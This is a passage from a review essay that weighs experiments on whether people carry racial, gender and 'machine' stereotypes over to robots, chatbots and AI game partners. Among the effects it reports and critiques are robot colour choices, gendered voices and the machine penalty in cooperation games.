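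The largest effect in the model was an odds ratio of 5.93, which compares choices made after seeing stereotypical workers with choices made after seeing atypical ones, both within the second experiment. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* instead describes these participants as nearly six times more likely than the first group to choose a matching robot. A companion paper, *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026), gives the raw percentages. People chose the matching robot 19.2% of the time after seeing a stereotypical worker and 6.9% after seeing an atypical one. The first figure is a little under three times the second, and the raw odds ratio is about 3.2. The model's odds ratio is probably higher because it estimates the change for an individual participant, and participants differed greatly in their preferences.

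Even the raw gap is weak evidence of the effect of seeing a worker, because stereotypical and atypical workers match different robot colours. A stereotypical hospital worker, for example, matches the light robot, which was already the most popular choice for the hospital when there was nobody in the picture. In the first experiment, which showed no workers, participants chose the colours of the stereotypical workers 17.3% of the time, averaged over the four workplaces. They chose the colours of the atypical workers 7 or 8% of the time, depending on which of the two papers correctly describes those workers in the hospital and tutoring scenes.

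Most of the gap was there before participants saw a worker. The shifts that He and colleagues report in particular workplaces, such as more medium robots after participants saw an Asian tutor, may be real. But the 5.93 mostly reflects preferences that the first experiment already found, so it should not count as separate evidence of a strong priming effect.

### The reasons people gave

A preference for pale hospital robots and dark construction robots could have a practical explanation. Hospitals use white surfaces partly because dirt shows up on them, and a dark machine on a building site looks clean for longer. He and colleagues asked participants to explain each choice, and the companion paper analyses all 4,146 answers. The researchers developed a set of categories and used Google's Gemini model to sort the answers. The main category Gemini assigned matched the human coders' consensus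 for 83% of a test sample.

About 52% of the answers were practical, 22% concerned feelings such as trust or calm, 14.5% were personal preferences or claims that the choice was random, and 10% were about what a machine should look like. Only 48 answers, or 1.2%, mentioned identity or social expectations. Participants were rarely as open as the one who explained choosing a dark robot for the sports field by saying that most athletes are black.

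Cleanliness was the main reason in only 6.8% of answers about the hospital, so it can't explain the whole preference for light robots. Far more people said the robot looked approachable (29.7%) or professional (29.0%), but those answers are harder to interpret. Someone who thinks a pale robot looks professional may be thinking of a white doctor or a white coat, and one participant mentioned the coat. For construction, the most common practical reason was visibility (24.5%), while 10.1% of answers mentioned durability.

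He et al. suspect that many of the practical reasons people gave for their choices are rationalisations, produced after a stereotype had guided the choice. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the pattern of choices and did not measure it. The inference is also hard to test with these data, because if an answer that mentions race counts as bias and one that mentions dirt counts as hidden bias, no answer could count against the racial explanation. Other research they cite finds that people associate dark products with durability and light ones with ease of use, which could produce much the same choices without any thought of race. Adding a charcoal robot and a plain white one to the line-up would help separate the two explanations. If people chose charcoal for construction as readily as dark brown, race would explain little of that preference.

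One result suggests that people notice race in the more human-looking robots. The share of answers saying that a robot should look neutral, for example because it shouldn't have a race, rose from 2.5% for the least human-like design to 10.6% for the most human-like. People may see brown as skin rather than paint when it is on a humanoid body instead of a box. Some participants seem to have responded by avoiding skin tones rather than applying a stereotype.

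### Seeing a robot as a robot

Other researchers have found little racial stereotyping of robots. In *A Kind Apart*, Banks and Koban (2022) varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits. According to Scientific American, they concluded that these had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed instead to stereotype robots in general, placing them in a category of non-human agents. On this account, people do use a visible feature, as the argument predicts, but they use the fact that the robot is a machine.

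Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2, has watched people interact with robots in everyday settings in Europe and Asia. He told Scientific American that race had not emerged as a significant factor. This kind of fieldwork would miss a delay of eight milliseconds, and it can't show which robot a hospital would buy. But his observations so far suggest that the laboratory effects are too small to notice in ordinary life.

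Obadia also objects that American ideas about race dominate the research. The studies by Addison and colleagues and by He and colleagues both recruited only in the United States and used American racial categories. People elsewhere may have learned different associations with skin colour, so the results may not hold there. Bartneck, who led the original robot experiment, now also warns against sensationalism and says that nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine.

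### Racial labels without a racial body

A description can also give a machine a race. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) had people play a computer game called Pig Chase with an AI partner. The two players could corner a pig together for 25 points, or the human could leave through an exit for 5, and players lost a point for every move. Some participants read that the AI had learned by observing black people, others read that it had learned by observing white people, and a control group read nothing about race. Some also saw a photograph of a black or white person. Everyone actually had the same partner, a simple program that took the shortest path to the pig.

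Dulam and Dancy recruited 1,008 people and analysed the results of 935. The description of the AI that participants read had no significant effect on their scores by itself (p = .12). In every condition, they caught the pig in 60 to 70% of rounds and took the exit in 9 to 12%. But the effect of the description varied with the participant's race. Participants in a combined group of Asian, mixed-race and other backgrounds responded better to the AI described as white-trained than to the one described as black-trained, both in their scores and in their comments afterwards. Black participants rated the AI as intelligent regardless of their own scores.

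This is modest evidence for carry-over. Even someone who would ignore a robot's colour could find the label relevant, because an AI that had learned from one group of people might well behave like them. On the other hand, participants had fifteen rounds in which to see how their partner behaved.

AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners, can take on a race in conversation. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) told three small language models to answer as a person of a given race, gender, income and age, and gave them standard questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. All three models scored as more submissive when playing Asian men than when playing otherwise identical white men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80.

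Racial gaps in aggression scores varied much more between models. On a scale from 29 to 145, Ministral-14B scored black men 21 points and Indigenous men 32 points higher than white men. The gaps were about a third as large for Qwen 3.5-9B, and GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference for either group when given the same request.

Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Each participant chose a race and gender for a new chatbot, and the screen displayed both during the conversation. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to express the chosen race and told the other that it had no race and must not imply one. Most participants preferred the second version, and some thought it portrayed their chosen race better. Their expectations led them to perceive that race in replies written without it.

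Twelve people are too few to show how common this is. The suggested opening questions also came from the aggression and submissiveness questionnaires, because race had seemed unimportant in earlier trials with ordinary small talk. Most participants said they had never given a companion a race before the study, and one had assumed that the skin colour of his companion's avatar was random. The interviews show how a label can shape what people perceive once they pay attention to it, but also suggest that many users normally don't.

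### Can a robot have a race?

In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow (2019), a philosopher at Monash University and a co-author of the original robot shooter experiment, argues that robots can have a race even though they have no ancestors and no experience of racism. He starts from the view that race is a social category rather than a biological one, and that people belong to a race because others treat them as members of it. On this view, a robot has a race in the same sense if most people who meet it respond to it as they would to a white or a black person. Sparrow compares this to a robot's legs, which everyone is happy to call legs although they are nothing like human legs.

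Sparrow (2019), in *Do robots have race?*, says that for a robot to have a race, people would have to identify it by race and treat it differently as a result. Whether a particular robot meets these conditions is an empirical question. The first seems fairly well supported for humanoid robots in human skin tones, since most participants assign them a race when asked. The evidence for the second is much weaker. It consists of small delays in a shooting game, job choices with several possible explanations, and scores that depended on who was playing.

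Sparrow adds that a robot's race could affect its behaviour. Suppose two otherwise identical robots, one black and one white, learn from the people they meet. If people treat them differently, the robots will learn different things and eventually act differently. People's expectations would then be self-fulfilling, as employers' low expectations of a group can be.

Designers face a dilemma if robots have a race. Sparrow counted 125 humanoid robots in a research database and found that 90 were mostly or entirely white, while only three were mainly black or brown. Engineers may have chosen white plastic because it looks futuristic, but Sparrow argues that their intentions don't decide how other people see the robots. If people see them as white, the industry is treating white people as the standard human being. But most robots exist to take orders, and the word "robot" comes from the Czech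 for forced labour, so making them black or brown would risk presenting black and brown people as servants or slaves.

Sparrow suggests avoiding the problem by building robots to which people don't assign a race, for example by making them blue or green. The popularity of silver and teal in the experiment by He and colleagues suggests that customers would accept this, but it doesn't establish that these colours stop people from assigning a race. Sparrow thinks people may still see a silver robot as white, or see a robot in a servant's role as black or brown whatever its colour. Users might also infer race from other features or from the setting, as He and colleagues warn.

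A more drastic option is to build robots that don't look human. People don't assign a race to a toaster, but a robot without a face or arms loses some of the gestures and expressions that make humanoid robots easy to work with. A nonhuman shape would also not be enough if the machine came with a racial label, since the companion users saw race in a text chatbot that had no body.

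## How people treat machines that are given a gender or clothes

Companies routinely give their products a gender, whereas researchers had to recolour robots to give them a race. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Gender is therefore a more everyday test of carry-over of content, which here means whether people apply their beliefs about women and men to machines.

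### Computers as social actors

Long before today's chatbots, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", just like their dealings with each other. They thought everyone responds this way, even to simple equipment, and that thinking about it doesn't stop it. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors". If it is right, a woman's voice should be enough to make people judge a computer as they would judge a woman.

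Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green tested in 1997 whether people judge a computer by the gender of its voice, using a program that tutored participants aloud. Although the voice had no bearing on the information in the program, participants thought the computer knew more about love and relationships when the voice was female, and more about computers when it was male.

A later attempt to reproduce the result, with 85 Californian students and modern synthetic voices, failed. Each student heard ten facts about relationships and ten about technology, one set in a male voice and the other in a female voice. The voice's gender had no significant effect on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likeable they thought the tutor was. However, students who heard a Spanish accent rated the tutor as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than those who heard an American one, although they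 remembered the facts equally well. The sample was small, but the study detected the accent effect, so it would probably have detected a gender effect of the same size.

### Hair and faces

Eyssel and Hegel (2012), in *(S)he's got the look*, looked for gender stereotypes in people's reactions to a robot's face. According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, they showed 60 students pictures of two robot heads that were identical except that one had short hair and straight lips, and the other had longer hair and slightly curved lips. The students thought the short-haired robot was more assertive and dominant, and better at guarding a house or repairing equipment. They thought the long-haired one was more polite and affectionate, and better at housework and care.

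Reviewers disagree about how typical this result is. Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, reviewed 46 studies published up to 2018 and concluded that people see robots as male by default and apply human gender stereotypes to them. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022) reviews 35 papers in which researchers varied a humanoid robot's gender. The robot's gender had a significant overall effect on only 22 of the 132 outcomes measured. Chance would produce six or seven at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real. But the robot's gender had no significant overall effect on any of the ten measures of competence or the 15 measures of likeability.

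The effects that did appear mostly followed stereotypes about personality and suitable jobs, and they came mainly from experiments with pictures. Participants' own gender affected another 16 outcomes, half of which favoured robots of the participant's gender and half robots of the other gender. Poor experiments may explain some of the missing effects, because 13 of the papers never checked whether participants saw the robot's gender as intended.

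Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, showed 89 people a picture of Pepper, a humanoid robot, either as Alexander in a blue tie or as Alexandra in a pink scarf. A short text described the robot as either analysing hospital data or giving patients emotional support. Participants thought it was more competent at the analytical job, whatever its gender. But the tie may not have been enough to make Pepper seem male. In an earlier test, 12 people had rated the pictures on a nine-point scale from mostly male to mostly female, and had given the robot with the tie 5.6, slightly on the female side.

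Grassini et al. (2026) reproduced half of the original pattern. People thought masculine-looking robots were better suited to traditionally masculine tasks, but a robot's looks made no difference for traditionally feminine tasks. Eyssel herself, writing with Sparrow and Horn in *Do Robots Have Sex?* (2023), called for larger samples and experiments with real robots, because reactions to a video or a written scenario may only reveal people's preconceptions about robots.

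### Partners labelled male or female

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, measured choices that affected people's pay, rather than opinions such as whether a long-haired robot should do the housework. They had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 70 points if they both cooperate and 30 if they both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 100, so each has a reason to defect, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

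After two introductory rounds, each participant played one round with each of eight partners. The screen described four as human and four as AI bots. Each set had one male partner, one female, one non-binary and one who did not identify with a gender. None of the partners was real, and the program chose their moves at random. The table shows the percentage of participants who cooperated with each partner.

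| Partner's gender | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2 | 55.0 |
| Non-binary | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| No gender | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| Male | 39.1 | 40.3 |

People cooperated most with female partners and least with male ones, whether the partner was supposedly human or AI. The gender effect may be smaller for AI, since the gap between female and male partners was 15 points for AI and 23 for humans. Bazazi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two columns of the table, but their test compared just four pairs of percentages and could easily have missed one. A rough calculation from the raw percentages puts the difference between the gaps at 8 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the effect for AI could be as large as the effect for humans or much smaller.

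Most of the apparent drop came from women. They cooperated with 69% of female and 38% of male human partners, a gap of 31 points, compared with 17 points for AI partners. Men's gap barely changed, at 14 points for humans and 12 for AI.

Participants also predicted what each partner would do, which helps to explain why they treated them differently. Bazazi and colleagues emphasise exploitation, which here means defecting against a partner whom you expect to cooperate. This was the motive in 49% of defections against female partners but only 18% of those against male partners. Participants expected female partners to cooperate far more often than male ones, so they had more opportunities to exploit them, and the gap does not by itself show that people are more willing to take advantage of women.

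Combining the published percentages for human and AI partners shows that participants expected cooperation in about 73% of rounds with female partners and 40% of rounds with male ones. When they expected cooperation, they defected about 28% of the time against both. So they were no more willing to exploit a female partner they expected to cooperate than a male one, and the gender gap came almost entirely from their predictions. This looks like statistical rather than taste-based discrimination.

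The predictions were not very accurate, though. Bazazi and colleagues consider them justified because women tend to cooperate more than men. In their experiment, women cooperated with human partners 54% of the time and men 49%, a difference of five points, but participants' predictions about female and male partners differed by 33 points. Bazazi and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 272 studies that found no significant overall difference in cooperation between men and women.

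The experiment may overstate how much an ordinary assistant's gender affects cooperation, because participants had an unusual reason to take the bots' gender seriously. The instructions said that the bots had learned by watching humans and playing each other, and then had to identify with a gender based on their experience of the game. Participants could reasonably conclude that "female" bots played differently. A user who picks an assistant's voice from a menu has no such reason to expect different behavior.

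### Managers with and without a face

Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, tested how people react when a gendered machine judges them. They put 556 American adults in teams of three and asked each team to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects. Each team had a fictitious manager, introduced as human or AI and as male, female or of unspecified gender, who appeared to award the "best player" an extra 50 pence. A program chose the winner at random.

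Winners came to think better of their managers, and losers came to think worse of theirs. Among losers, ratings fell most for female AI managers, although the differences between managers were statistically significant only among men. Winners gave female human managers the lowest ratings. Cui and Yasseri conclude that the bias against women in leadership extends to AI.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The study had six kinds of manager and one winner per team, so each kind had only about 30 winners and 60 losers, and the analysis then split these groups by sex. Many of the reported effects also come from comparing people who lost under a particular manager with people who won under a male human one, so the effect of the manager's gender can't be separated from the disappointment of losing.

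A much larger follow-up did not find the same penalty. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) used the same game with AI managers only. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 1,157 participants read a description that referred to the manager as "she", "he" or "the manager". Some read that the manager was a confident problem-solver who took the initiative, while others read that it sometimes struggled with complex problems and preferred guidance. Participants later rated its fairness, trustworthiness, competence and leadership, as well as how much they would like it as a teammate and want to work with it.

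Gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings, even among losers. The description of the manager's ability mattered mainly to losers, who rated the manager described as capable higher on all six. Someone judging by individual evidence should respond this way, although the description was only a claim about ability and not a record of performance. Winning or losing had the largest effect, explaining between 4.6 and 7.5% of the variation in each rating after allowing for the other factors, while the description of ability explained at most 1.4%.

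In the second experiment, 1,348 participants saw a picture of the manager's face instead of a description. To make the faces, Han and colleagues had 152 other people repeatedly pick which of two distorted versions of the same face looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. Averaging the chosen versions produced a picture of how people imagine such a manager.

This time, participants rated feminine-looking managers as more trustworthy and competent than masculine-looking ones, although Han and colleagues had predicted a different effect. The difference appeared mainly among winners, and gender explained less than 1% of the variation in either rating. Gender had no significant overall effect on ratings of fairness or leadership, or on willingness to work with the manager.

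Han and colleagues argue that faces trigger gender stereotypes that text does not. This is plausible, but they compare two separate experiments, and their analysis of the second has a weakness. Participants often disagreed about whether a face looked male or female, so Han and colleagues grouped the faces by each participant's own impression instead of the version they had assigned. They asked for this impression at the end, after the award. By then, trusting a manager might have made participants more inclined to call its face feminine.

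### Robots in clothes

Clothes are easier to change than a face, but *Material Driven HRI Design* (2026) reports that only 14 of the 271 robots in a large catalogue had any. Research on robot clothing is also scarce. Yoshiwara and Kobayashi (2021) noted in *Effect on User Impression of Robot's Task Dependent Uniform* that few researchers had dressed robots. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) still reported no known work on how clothing changes people's perception of a robot, although Neuteboom and de Graaf had by then tested the effect of a tie and a scarf.

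In preliminary tests for *Designing Robot Identity* (2024), people suggested jobs for a robot. Twelve of the 64 people who saw it in clothes meant for a medical role mentioned medical work, compared with one of the 29 who saw it without clothes. Of the 54 who saw it dressed as a hotel receptionist, 29 mentioned customer service. The clothes did not significantly affect how expensive or high-quality people thought the robot was.

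People seem to use a robot's clothes to judge what it is for, but not how good it is. This is sensible, since an owner who dresses a robot as a receptionist probably wants it to work as one. People judge each other less sensibly, rating a man as more competent when his clothes look slightly more expensive. None of these robot experiments compared cheap-looking clothes with expensive-looking ones, so they can't show whether people would make the same mistake about a machine.

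A uniform may also give a robot some authority. In a student poster, Almog, Cohen and Levy report that people rated a robot higher for obedience and trust when it wore clothes, and that a blue uniform generally got the highest ratings. But the ratings came from a questionnaire, and people who say they would obey a robot in uniform may not do so.

### From machines back to people

Gendered machines could also influence people's beliefs about each other. Critics worry that if most assistants sound female, users will come to associate women with taking orders. This assumes that users hear the assistant as a woman, but Mooshammer and Etzrodt point to research in which people sometimes regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else.

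Some commercial voices carry more obvious stereotypes. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) played people sexualised AI voices from a popular platform, reading either sexualised or neutral text. Listeners more often chose sexualised and submissive words for the female-sounding voices, and associated the male-sounding ones with dominance. Listeners may have already held these stereotypes, or they may have been accurately describing voices designed to sound submissive. In the second case, users who did not already hold the stereotype could learn it from the product.

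A chatbot can also state a stereotype outright. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more likely to believe a stereotype when the chatbot stating it seems human. In the experiment with 990 people, an animation that made the chatbot appear to be typing increased women's belief that men are better at mathematics.

Their later paper, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, reports four preregistered experiments with 2,774 American adults. Politically conservative women thought a chatbot's claim about mathematics was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men did not. Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that people are most easily persuaded of stereotypes they are already inclined to believe. For the last experiment, the researchers therefore chose a different stereotype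 that liberal women find more plausible.

Liberal women then showed an indirect effect, in which lifelike features made the chatbot seem more human and trustworthy, which was associated with greater belief in its claims. This is weaker evidence than an overall increase in belief, because the experimenters controlled the chatbot's features but not how much each person trusted it. The main effect has also narrowed from women in general to conservative women, so the experiments are worth repeating with new participants.

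These experiments concern human-likeness rather than gender. They suggest that a lifelike chatbot can make some people more willing to accept a stereotype it states, but not that a female voice changes what anyone thinks of women. Human-likeness may also affect how people see each other in other ways. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people who dealt with emotionally intelligent robots or assistants saw the machines as more human, and could then come to see other people as less human.

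The more specific worry is that ordering a female-voiced assistant around makes people treat women worse. Bazazi and colleagues warn that discriminating against gendered AI could create harmful habits, but they did not measure how participants treated anyone afterwards. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* identifies a gap in research on how stereotyping robots affects attitudes towards people. A good test would randomly assign people a male-voiced or female-voiced assistant for several weeks, then measure how they treat women in an unrelated task.

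## How people treat a partner because it is an AI

Being an AI is itself a visible feature, which people can recognize from a label, a metal body or a style of writing. Banks and Koban found that people stereotype robots as robots, which suggests that people might pay less attention to an AI's apparent race and sex. But in a prisoner's dilemma that Bazazi and colleagues ran, people still treated AI partners differently by gender, and that gap was much larger than the average gap of about three points between human and AI partners.

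Other researchers have left race and sex out and varied only whether the partner is an AI. How much this changes the way people treat the partner depends heavily on what they have to decide.

### Agreeing with an AI

People favour their own group even when a coin flip or a taste in paintings decides who belongs to it. Psychologists call a group based on such an arbitrary distinction a *minimal group*. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, tested whether the same favouritism extends to AI. Their experiment was more minimal than usual because it had no groups, and participants only agreed or disagreed with one other agent.

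The 500 American participants saw clouds of blue dots for a second and a half and guessed whether the number of dots was above or below a reference number. The two numbers were always equal, so neither answer was right. Half of the participants believed that another person had done the same task, and the other half believed that an AI agent had. They then awarded this partner points, which would supposedly become money. Each choice set how many points the partner would get if it had given the same answer as the participant, and how many if it had given the other answer.

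Zhuang and colleagues turned these choices into scores from −12 to 12, where 0 means agreement made no difference and a positive score means participants rewarded it. They had predicted higher scores for AI, because many people distrust algorithms. The three average scores for AI were 3.5, 1.3 and 3.0, and those for humans were almost the same. The estimated difference was 0.05, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.61. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it were unrelated to their scores.

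An arbitrary disagreement therefore counts against an AI about as much as it counts against a person. People may still treat the two differently overall. The scores compare an agent that agrees and one that disagrees, so they wouldn't show whether a participant wanted to give every AI less. Participants never had to divide points between a person and an AI, and they gave up nothing by being generous, because they could never keep the points themselves.

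### Exploiting a known machine

People behave differently when kindness to a machine costs them money. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, in which people became more selfish and tried to exploit the artificial players. This may be because they expect a machine to be selfish and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that.

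Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in *Algorithm exploitation*. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each, and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Among second players, 75% chose the even split when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. Yet they had expected trust from the AI about as often as from the human (83% and 79%).

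The prisoner's dilemma produced a smaller gap, with 49% of players cooperating with humans and 36% with AI. The gap remained among players who expected their partner to cooperate, with 71% cooperating with humans and 54% with AI. In another game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner would outscore the partner but earn fewer points than by cooperating. Cooperation rates in that game were 86% with humans and 80% with AI, too close to tell apart, so a wish to beat the machine can't be the main explanation. In a further game, people who exploited a kind AI felt less guilty than people who exploited a kind human.

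Players treated female and male partners differently because they predicted different behaviour from them, but they treat AI and human partners differently even though they predict about the same behaviour from both. The four-step argument doesn't easily explain this, because it applies when people lack information about a partner, and the second player in the Trust game already knows what the partner did.

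People may be less generous to a machine because they dislike machines, or because they think a program loses nothing when it ends up with zero points. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that experimenters had told participants very different things about what happens to a machine's earnings, and some had told them nothing. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were much more generous to a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. Those who were told nothing about the earnings showed only weak concern for the machine.

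Some of what researchers call the "machine penalty" is therefore a reasonable response to who gets hurt, but perhaps not all of it. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But people might have behaved better if a particular person, rather than an institution, had stood to lose.

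The penalty also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players. Among Japanese second players in the Trust game, 66% chose the even split with a human and 56% with an AI. This 10-point gap was not statistically significant and was clearly smaller than the American gap of 41 points. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

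Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan. That claim is a little too strong, because a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten points. The data are also from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, so players in both countries had little experience of machines that can hold a conversation.

### Fifty rounds with the same partner

Players in a one-shot game have no chance to learn about their partner. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning program. The researchers lied to about half of the players about what kind of partner they had, to separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour.

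The program was slightly better than people at getting others to cooperate (46% against 41%). But it got about ten percentage points less cooperation when players knew it was a program than when it passed as human. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had just done. The gap lasted to the end of the game.

If players were weighing a prior against individual evidence, fifty rounds should have left very little of the prior. However, the label also affected the evidence. When players defected, the program lowered its expectations and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so players' distrust could be self-fulfilling. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

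### Partners that can talk

More recent experiments use language models, and the results are more favourable to the machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Participants knew when they were playing an AI. Without chat, they cooperated in 49% of rounds, even though the model almost always cooperated in the first round. One conversation before each game raised this to 84%.

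Participants who could chat before every round cooperated with the model 85% of the time, about eight percentage points more than participants who played another person under the same rules. The most common strategy with the model was to cooperate every time, whereas with a person it was to copy the partner's last move.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no machine penalty once people can talk to the machine. But they had no human pairs who played without chat, so they can't tell whether there was a penalty for chat to remove. The human pairs also played at a different university and had 40 seconds to talk instead of 120. These differences could account for an eight-point difference in results, but they would be less likely to account for a penalty as large as the one in the American Trust game.

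Even after talking with a machine, people cooperate less with some kinds of machine than with humans. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with agents labelled as machines before each decision. Agents set up to act fairly got as much cooperation as humans did. Selfish agents got less, and so did agents that nearly always cooperated. The last result fits the exploitation account, since a machine that cooperates whatever happens is the easiest to take advantage of. GPT-5.2 was harder to exploit because it punished defection for longer than people did.

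The label can also make little or no difference when an AI is one member of a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people in groups of four, each with three people and a simple program labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, members decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which grew by half and was split equally among all four. Contributions differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens.

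This result is weaker evidence about the effect of the AI label than it appears, because participants saw only the group's total and could not tell what the AI had done. It also hardly mattered to them whether the AI gave everything or nothing. Anyone who held back to exploit the AI would also have taken money from two people. Mutzner and colleagues point out that Makovi and colleagues did find a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines.

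The penalty for AI partners in two-player games has persisted with language models. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people became less prosocial across several games when they knew the other player was GPT.

### Do robots make people seem more alike?

People who see machines as outsiders may come to see all humans as members of their own group. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants. In the most informative study, 729 people imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its workers, whose photographs and job titles they saw. The workers were white, black and Asian, and some participants also saw robot workers.

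When all the workers were human, participants gave black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29, which could be due to chance. This reduction was statistically significant, but the reduction in the gap for Asian workers, from $2.58 to $1.18, was not. An equal split would have given each worker $100, so all of these gaps are small.

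Two of the other studies used a weaker measure. Participants rated how they would feel about, for example, an immigrant as their doctor or someone of another religion marrying their child. Those who first rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, or read about robots marrying people, rated the human groups higher than other participants did. But participants did not rate their own group, so the comparison with robots may have made a son-in-law of any religion seem better without making religious differences matter less.

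Across all six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate that thinking about robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. One study found no overall effect, which they attribute to chance or a distracting task. In their data from 37 countries, however, explicit prejudice rose more in the countries that automated fastest, partly through unemployment. They suggest that people grow closer when they see robots as a separate group, and more divided when they see them as competition for jobs. Thinking about robots may reduce the importance of race, but only slightly and for a few minutes.

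### Prejudice or a sound prior?

The games measure how people treat a machine's interests. How much weight people should give a machine's work is a separate dispute.

Some people who use AI a lot think that others dismiss it out of prejudice. They argue that AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that these tasks change as developers update the models. They say the only way to learn which tasks the systems do well is to keep giving them work. In their view, someone who tried a chatbot once, saw it fail and never went back is judging a version that has since been replaced.

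The opposing argument is that bad AI writing takes more effort to detect. Readers can often recognize bad human writing within a few lines, from poor spelling or sentences that don't follow from each other. AI writing rarely has these flaws, even when the ideas are bad, so a reader has to work through the whole argument to discover that it is empty. AI has also made such text very easy to produce. A reader who stops when she notices signs of AI will sometimes miss a decent article, but she loses little by doing so.

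Both sides can be right because they are talking about different averages. One is the average quality of what a current model produces when a competent person asks it for help. The other is the average quality of the AI-written text that strangers publish, which can be low even if the models are excellent, because people can now publish fluent prose without effort. A reader makes a mistake if she judges one by the other, for example by refusing to let a model check her code because the AI-written posts in her feed are dull.

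An accurate average can also go out of date. Suppose a model's answers used to deserve 40 points out of 100 on average and now deserve 70. A reader who still relies on the old average, and gives it the same weight as her own impression of an answer (γ = 0.5), will underrate every answer by 15 points.

Human groups seldom change this much in a year, so a prior about AI needs updating far more often than a prior about people. It may also be harder to update, because a reader who skips everything that looks AI-written never sees the improvement. Players in Toma City similarly kept underrating the groups they had stopped visiting. Skipping most AI text can be sensible, but the reader needs to read some occasionally to check whether it still is.

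One compromise is to use the label when choosing what to read, but ignore it when judging something already read. This is roughly right when the reader can check the work herself. If she can run code and test it thoroughly, γ is close to 1 and it hardly matters who wrote it. If she can't check a medical claim, γ is much lower and the source should still count. The same applies to work by an unknown human author.

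People only partly behave as if they were using a sound prior. Anwar and Georgalos cite a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues, in which people preferred AI to humans only when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Taking capability into account is sensible. But Zhuang and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes reject algorithms' decisions even when the evidence shows that those decisions are more accurate than human ones. People also generally prefer art by humans, although they often can't tell it from AI art. They may value the human effort behind a picture, which is a legitimate preference but not a prediction about how good the picture will look.

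The reaction can extend to people who use AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that participants paid to punish others for using language models, and punished heavier use more. A low opinion of AI-written work might explain why people would pay less for it, but not why they would spend their own money to punish the user. Participants also punished people who claimed light use more harshly than people whose light use they could observe. Doubting such claims may be reasonable, but the punishment gives light users a reason not to disclose their use. As more of them stay silent, readers can infer less from a missing AI label about who wrote the text.

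## How AI systems judge people from their appearance

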